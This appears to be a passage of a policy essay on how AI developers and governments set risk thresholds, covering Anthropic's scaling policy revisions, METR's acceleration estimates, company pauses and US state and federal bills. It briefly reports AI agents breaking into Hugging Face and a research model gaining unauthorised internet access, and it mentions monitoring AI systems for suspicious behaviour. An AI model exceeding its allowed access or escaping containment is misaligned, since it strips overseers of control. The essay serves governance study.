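| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic; a model can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
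| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A revised way of applying the threshold, with some changes of substance |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that likely relate to automation |

The February change was the most important because it removed the entry-level threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was finding it harder to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. Crossing it would have obliged the company to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Under version 3.0, a model must be far more capable to reach the threshold, and the closest equivalent to the affirmative case is a recommendation to the industry.

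The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid the obligation. A complete rewrite of the policy takes time, and the company had already promised sabotage risk reports for its most capable models. It may also have concluded that replacing junior researchers was not dangerous in itself. But a threshold that a company can replace as its models approach it does not bind the company the way a regulator's limit binds an airline.

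Anthropic revised the policy again five weeks later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The company described most of the changes as clarifications but acknowledged that those to this threshold were partly substantive. It also wrote that it might consider pausing even where the policy did not call for a delay. In the July revision, the company excluded from the threshold cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes, and it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

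The current test for doubled progress is demanding. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubled progress would mean two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold. The pace must also be double the fastest the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double progress.

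### From "in line with current trends" to "met"

On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still judged the risk from automated research to be low. It wrote that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and was speeding up their work "in line with current trends".

Two months later, METR published the results of an investigation that took about 11 weeks and used internal data and staff interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed much of the increase to AI. This does not by itself mean that Anthropic had met its threshold, since the policy compares the pace with what the company would expect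 without significant AI help, not with the previous year.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains how close the result was. Anthropic had reported an acceleration factor below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

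The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, so the numbers alone cannot settle the question. METR aptly calls this an early warning threshold. If a developer can cross it while the catastrophic risk is still low, it marks when to prepare for danger rather than how much danger the developer will accept.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

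Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the company's account changed within weeks. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. It had reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not from what its existing models had done.

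The day before, Anthropic had announced two new configurations of its best model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Zinner, the company wrote in the system card that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes how the card handles automated research.

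The two documents are compatible. The card covers one model, while the prospectus covers the company's expected rate of progress. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling. Including expectations is wise because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced the models, so a company that waited for them would recognize the acceleration late. But a forecast is harder to check, and Anthropic did not disclose in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

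The news also appeared in an odd place, a document for investors. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A company selling shares has to disclose significant risks to its business. Under the safety policy, Anthropic uses Risk Reports, published every three to six months, to discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds. The decision may therefore have become public sooner under securities law than it would have under the safety policy.

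### What the policy required in November

For models or progress at this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems
- assess its models' behavior systematically, using adversarial tests and methods that examine a model's internal workings
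- find weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than the outsiders whom it pays to look for them
- publish its progress in Risk Reports, with at least one external reviewer.

None of these actions is a pause, and Anthropic had finished some of the work before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached its goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared the results with those from its bug bounty programs, which tested its filters for biological weapons.

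The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing the weights. Its controls should also restrict its own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but does not guarantee that it will meet these recommendations.

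Anthropic must delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparably capable models can make that argument for their own models, it must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it.

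These clauses put the burden of proof on those who favor delay. A company rarely has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies, in which case it would use its best judgment. Two companies with identical clauses could both continue because each is unsure about the other, even though each would have waited if it had known the other was being careful.

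The November decision also left it unclear whether any existing model counted as "highly capable", the category to which both duties to delay apply. Anthropic defines highly capable models as those it concludes have crossed the automated research threshold. It had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and it based the decision on future models and its overall progress. The clause on having a lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so whether it applied depends on timing that the company did not disclose.

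### The delay and the release pause at Anthropic

On 30 November, Anthropic went further than its policy clearly required. Amodei announced in his essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

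The timing is weak evidence that the threshold caused the training delay, even though the announcement came 20 days after the amended prospectus. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down as early as September, before the company declared the threshold met. He attributed the delay to the state of the company's security and alignment work and wrote that no incident had prompted it. The threshold decision may have contributed, since a company that expects faster progress has more reason to strengthen its safeguards first. The same worries may also have led to both decisions separately.

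Either way, the delay is evidence against the strongest criticism of version 3.0. In October, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later, it slowed down without waiting for its competitors, at some disadvantage to itself.

Anthropic's voluntary delay still differs from a limit because the company chose its length and can end it without breaking any commitment in its policy. The company also did not specify a level of risk that would require another delay. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This commitment depends on what the company believes, which only the company can determine.

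### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clause on competitors resembles Anthropic's old exception, but OpenAI must disclose any weakening of its safeguards, so outsiders should learn when it uses the clause. Google instead counts competitors' public models as one factor in its ordinary decisions about residual risk. A rival's release could therefore make a Google model acceptable without Google invoking any exception.

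The companies also differ in what they would halt. Google's rule for misuse covers release, while OpenAI's Critical level also covers development. Once OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework applied to work inside the company as well as to the planned release.

OpenAI halted some of its work twice around that time. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

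The second pause was a response to an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The first is harder to classify because it came a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in the same month that the company warned that Astra might meet its Critical threshold. The break-in and the threshold both concerned the same hacking ability, so each gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its controls, and the timing doesn't show whether one or both led to the pause.

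An incident may lead to a pause more easily than crossing a threshold does, because an incident leaves less to argue about. When a model gets through a barrier meant to contain it, the company knows that a safeguard has failed and can pause until it fixes the fault. When a model crosses a capability threshold, nothing has gone wrong yet, and the company must decide whether the remaining risk is high enough to justify stopping. A stated risk tolerance would help with that decision, but neither company has published one.

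## Who should decide what level of risk is acceptable

If a frontier developer did publish a numerical risk tolerance, the company would still have chosen the number itself. The AI RMF allows this, although it notes that law and policy can influence the choice. Letting the company decide suits a retailer's website, since unhappy customers can shop elsewhere. It is much harder to defend for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, which could harm people who never used the model.

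### The argument for a public limit

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but regard regulators as "the most legitimate actors" to define them. The main reason is that most of the people who would die in an engineered epidemic are not the developer's customers, staff or shareholders. They have not agreed to the risk, can't avoid it by refusing to use the product, and receive only part of the benefit.

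The AI RMF treats risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk, which fits people who risk only their own lives but not companies that put others at risk. A mountaineer may accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying on a climb without asking anyone's permission, but a company that exposed a town to the same risk would need a better justification than its own willingness to take it.

A very cautious company also makes a choice for other people. If it holds back a model for a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, it may delay medical research that would have saved thousands of lives. The patients have no more say in that decision than the potential victims of the disaster. The legitimacy argument therefore doesn't depend on a public limit being stricter than a private one.

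Whoever sets a limit also chooses an ethical viewpoint, usually without saying so. Koessler and colleagues associate risk thresholds mainly with the principle of utility, because thresholds concern overall harms and benefits, but a limit can also reflect fairness. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to vulnerable groups, such as people in schools, hospitals and prisons. A comparable rule for AI might give extra weight to risks to people in countries whose health systems could not cope with an outbreak. A company could adopt such a rule, but it has no special authority to decide how much a vulnerable person's safety should count.

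A regulator can apply one limit to every competitor, which eases the collective action problem that companies cite as a reason not to pause alone. It can also consult the public before setting that limit, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it developed its safety goals in the early 1980s.

However, national regulators also have a legitimacy problem, because a model released in California could contribute to an epidemic in Kenya, and an American agency is not accountable to Kenyans. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments declared that they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate safeguards, but they do not appear to have agreed on any since.

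### Expertise, speed and independence

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) relies on that knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

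Developers' knowledge of their own models is a good reason to let them estimate risk. It is a weaker reason to let them choose the limit, because how many deaths the public should tolerate is not a technical question. But a regulator still needs some technical knowledge to choose sensibly. A limit that no frontier model could meet would amount to a ban, and one far above companies' current risk levels would change nothing. To avoid both mistakes, the regulator would have to rely partly on data from companies that have a financial interest in where the limit is set.

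Public testing bodies might reduce that dependence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making NIST's testing center the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan objects that such plans depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet and that the government would develop with the companies it wants to measure.

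Speed is another difficulty for lawmakers. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Anthropic has revised its safety policy so often that a legislature could not have kept up.

But some parts of a rule go out of date faster than others. A list of dangerous abilities or required filters can be out of date within months. A limit such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people" can stay useful through several generations of technology, just as the UK's nuclear limits don't depend on the design of the reactor. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of risk thresholds, since a regulator that sets the level of risk doesn't have to commit to particular safeguards too early. The objection about speed is therefore stronger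 against laws that specify capabilities than against laws that specify a risk tolerance.

The regulator's independence also matters, because an agency that follows private instructions from politicians may be unable to explain its decisions. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at NIST's testing center, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In an August paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

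If that description is right, the federal government has already been deciding which risks are acceptable, without telling the public or the companies what the limit is. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make these decisions, but much of that claim depends on people being able to see the rule and argue against it.

### A survey of experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked experts about who should set thresholds. The OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford ran the project. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 rated their agreement with some or all of 98 statements between mid-September and mid-October 2024. A separate consultation was open to the public.

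Participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds and governments to be able to enforce them. They saw conflicts of interest as a problem, since companies may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

Participants agreed much less on how to choose the level. The statements listed several possible bases for a risk threshold, including cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, people's preferences and limits from other industries, but participants reached no consensus. Most thought a company should disclose publicly that it had exceeded a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

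The survey is useful evidence that experts from different sectors reject purely private limits, but it can't establish what the public would accept because its participants were specialists. Only about 127 of them answered the question about who should decide. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the questions may have implied that they are. Participants answered before California passed SB 53 and the EU finished its Code of Practice.

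### Rules that leave the level to the developer

The companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company sets its own thresholds and may define them by capability alone, though the companies agreed to seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

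The EU goes further. The AI Act requires measures for managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose models to be proportionate and to take the severity and probability of harm into account. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice define risk tiers, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. They proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, so public officials can at least question their reasoning.

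The Code still doesn't fix a level. METR has published sample frameworks to help companies comply, and one of them defines an unacceptable tier merely as a level at which the risk "would be unacceptable, without adequate safety and security measures". The company is then supposed to identify that level from its test results, its analysis of threats, and the scale and probability of harm. In a later sample that also draws on SB 53, METR (2025) cautioned that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels. Companies should therefore not treat a framework written for compliance as evidence that their models are safe enough.

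SB 53 does set a level of severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in one of several listed ways, such as through expert help with a biological weapon. The law addresses likelihood only through the word "material", which it doesn't define, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 60 people might or might not be material.

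SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they incorporate national and international standards. The AI RMF is the obvious American standard to use, but it refers companies to the law for a risk tolerance, and SB 53 doesn't set one.

Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and Anthropic uses it to evaluate models against tiers of capability. The law permits this approach and does not require Anthropic to state the likelihood of harm it would accept in each tier.

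Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes it harder for a company to ignore the limits it sets for itself, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely, so that it is less likely to violate them. The company can also amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

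New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill set no numerical limit for "unreasonable" risk, but a court could have overruled a company's judgment of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

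### Levels set from outside

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried to fill in what NIST left open. They maintain a profile that adapts the AI RMF to general-purpose AI models. Under Map 1.5, the profile advises developers to set tolerances that prevent unacceptable risks, and it connects this advice to NIST's instruction to stop work when catastrophic risks are present.

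*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman and colleagues at Berkeley, proposes thresholds for selected risks in eight categories, ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to deception, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. It recommends aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, since waiting for complete data could mean acting only after the harm. That is sensible advice for risks with no track record, but discrimination happens often enough to measure, so a regulator could reasonably demand more precision there. Neither Berkeley document is binding, so a developer that dislikes a recommended level can choose another.

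*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, would move the decision to government. NIST would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defense, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while models were in development.

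The proposal would give NIST a task it avoided in the AI RMF. Each company would no longer decide both how dangerous its model is and how much protection is enough. But the proposal takes its hazard levels from two existing systems, and neither works like a risk threshold. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities mainly by how far the consequences of an accident could reach. Biosafety levels match kinds of pathogen to laboratory precautions such as sealed cabinets and air filters. A laboratory can follow every precaution for its level even if no one has stated what yearly chance of a pathogen escaping is acceptable.

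Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the same biosafety levels, so hazard levels of this kind would resemble today's capability thresholds, except that the government would write them. This would make them more legitimate and consistent, since a company could not rewrite a level as its models approached it. To turn the levels into a risk tolerance, the agencies would also have to say how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. They could do so in the same six months if Congress asked.

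### A cost-benefit test in Congress

The main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does define what is acceptable. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and it uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

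Unlike "reasonable" or "adequate", this test can in principle be calculated. It doesn't fix a level of risk, though, because tolerable risk rises with expected benefit. The table shows the highest yearly chance of catastrophe that would pass the test for a model whose only risk is an attack killing 1 million people. It values each life at $10 million, so the attack would cost $10 trillion. All figures are illustrative.

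| Anticipated benefit per year | Highest chance of the attack that would pass |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 |

A developer that expects its model to be worth $100 billion a year could therefore accept an almost 1% yearly chance of a million deaths. No nuclear regulator would allow a risk close to that. The test also gives developers a reason to forecast large benefits, and it does not require them to reduce a risk further once the benefits exceed the expected harm, even if the next safeguard is cheap. Adding a firm upper limit on risk, as UK regulators do for nuclear plants, would fix the worst of these problems.

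The bill would require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organization to assess whether its safeguards reach the acceptable level, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The Commerce Department would license these verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its proposed methods, and an under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The numbers that define the acceptable level might first appear in these plans, and two verifiers could choose different ones.

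Developers would then have a reason to hire the more lenient verifier. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier could lose its license if models it had approved failed to reach acceptable levels of risk. But few such failures would show up in practice. If a verifier wrongly approved a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years would be 99%. The department would therefore have to check the verifiers' reasoning rather than wait for disasters.

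Developers would also publish what the bill calls "risk thresholds", used to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". These are capability thresholds. If the bill passes with this wording, companies could meet the requirement without stating a level of risk.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary could raise that figure but not lower it. As training methods improve, some equally dangerous models could take fewer operations to train and so fall outside the law.

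Senators have discussed other approaches, including a possible "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, September 2026). As in the AI RMF, the word "reasonable" leaves the acceptable level of risk open, but here an official, and probably later a court, would interpret it. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, but they didn't propose an acceptable level of risk.

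### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

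An internal control is a procedure, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights. An auditor can check whether a company has the procedure and follows it, but needs a separate risk limit to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standards could still include such a limit, but their subject makes that unlikely, and none of the terms announced so far specifies a tolerated likelihood of harm.

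In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier developers, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

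Companies that help write their own regulations can favor themselves. Giving officials the power to block training without a published standard would make this easier, because they would have to decide each case after hearing mostly from the developer. Amodei's outline includes no figure for how much risk would justify a block. If Congress adopted the plan, it could set that figure in the law or direct an agency to propose one for public comment, before the first developer asked for an exception.
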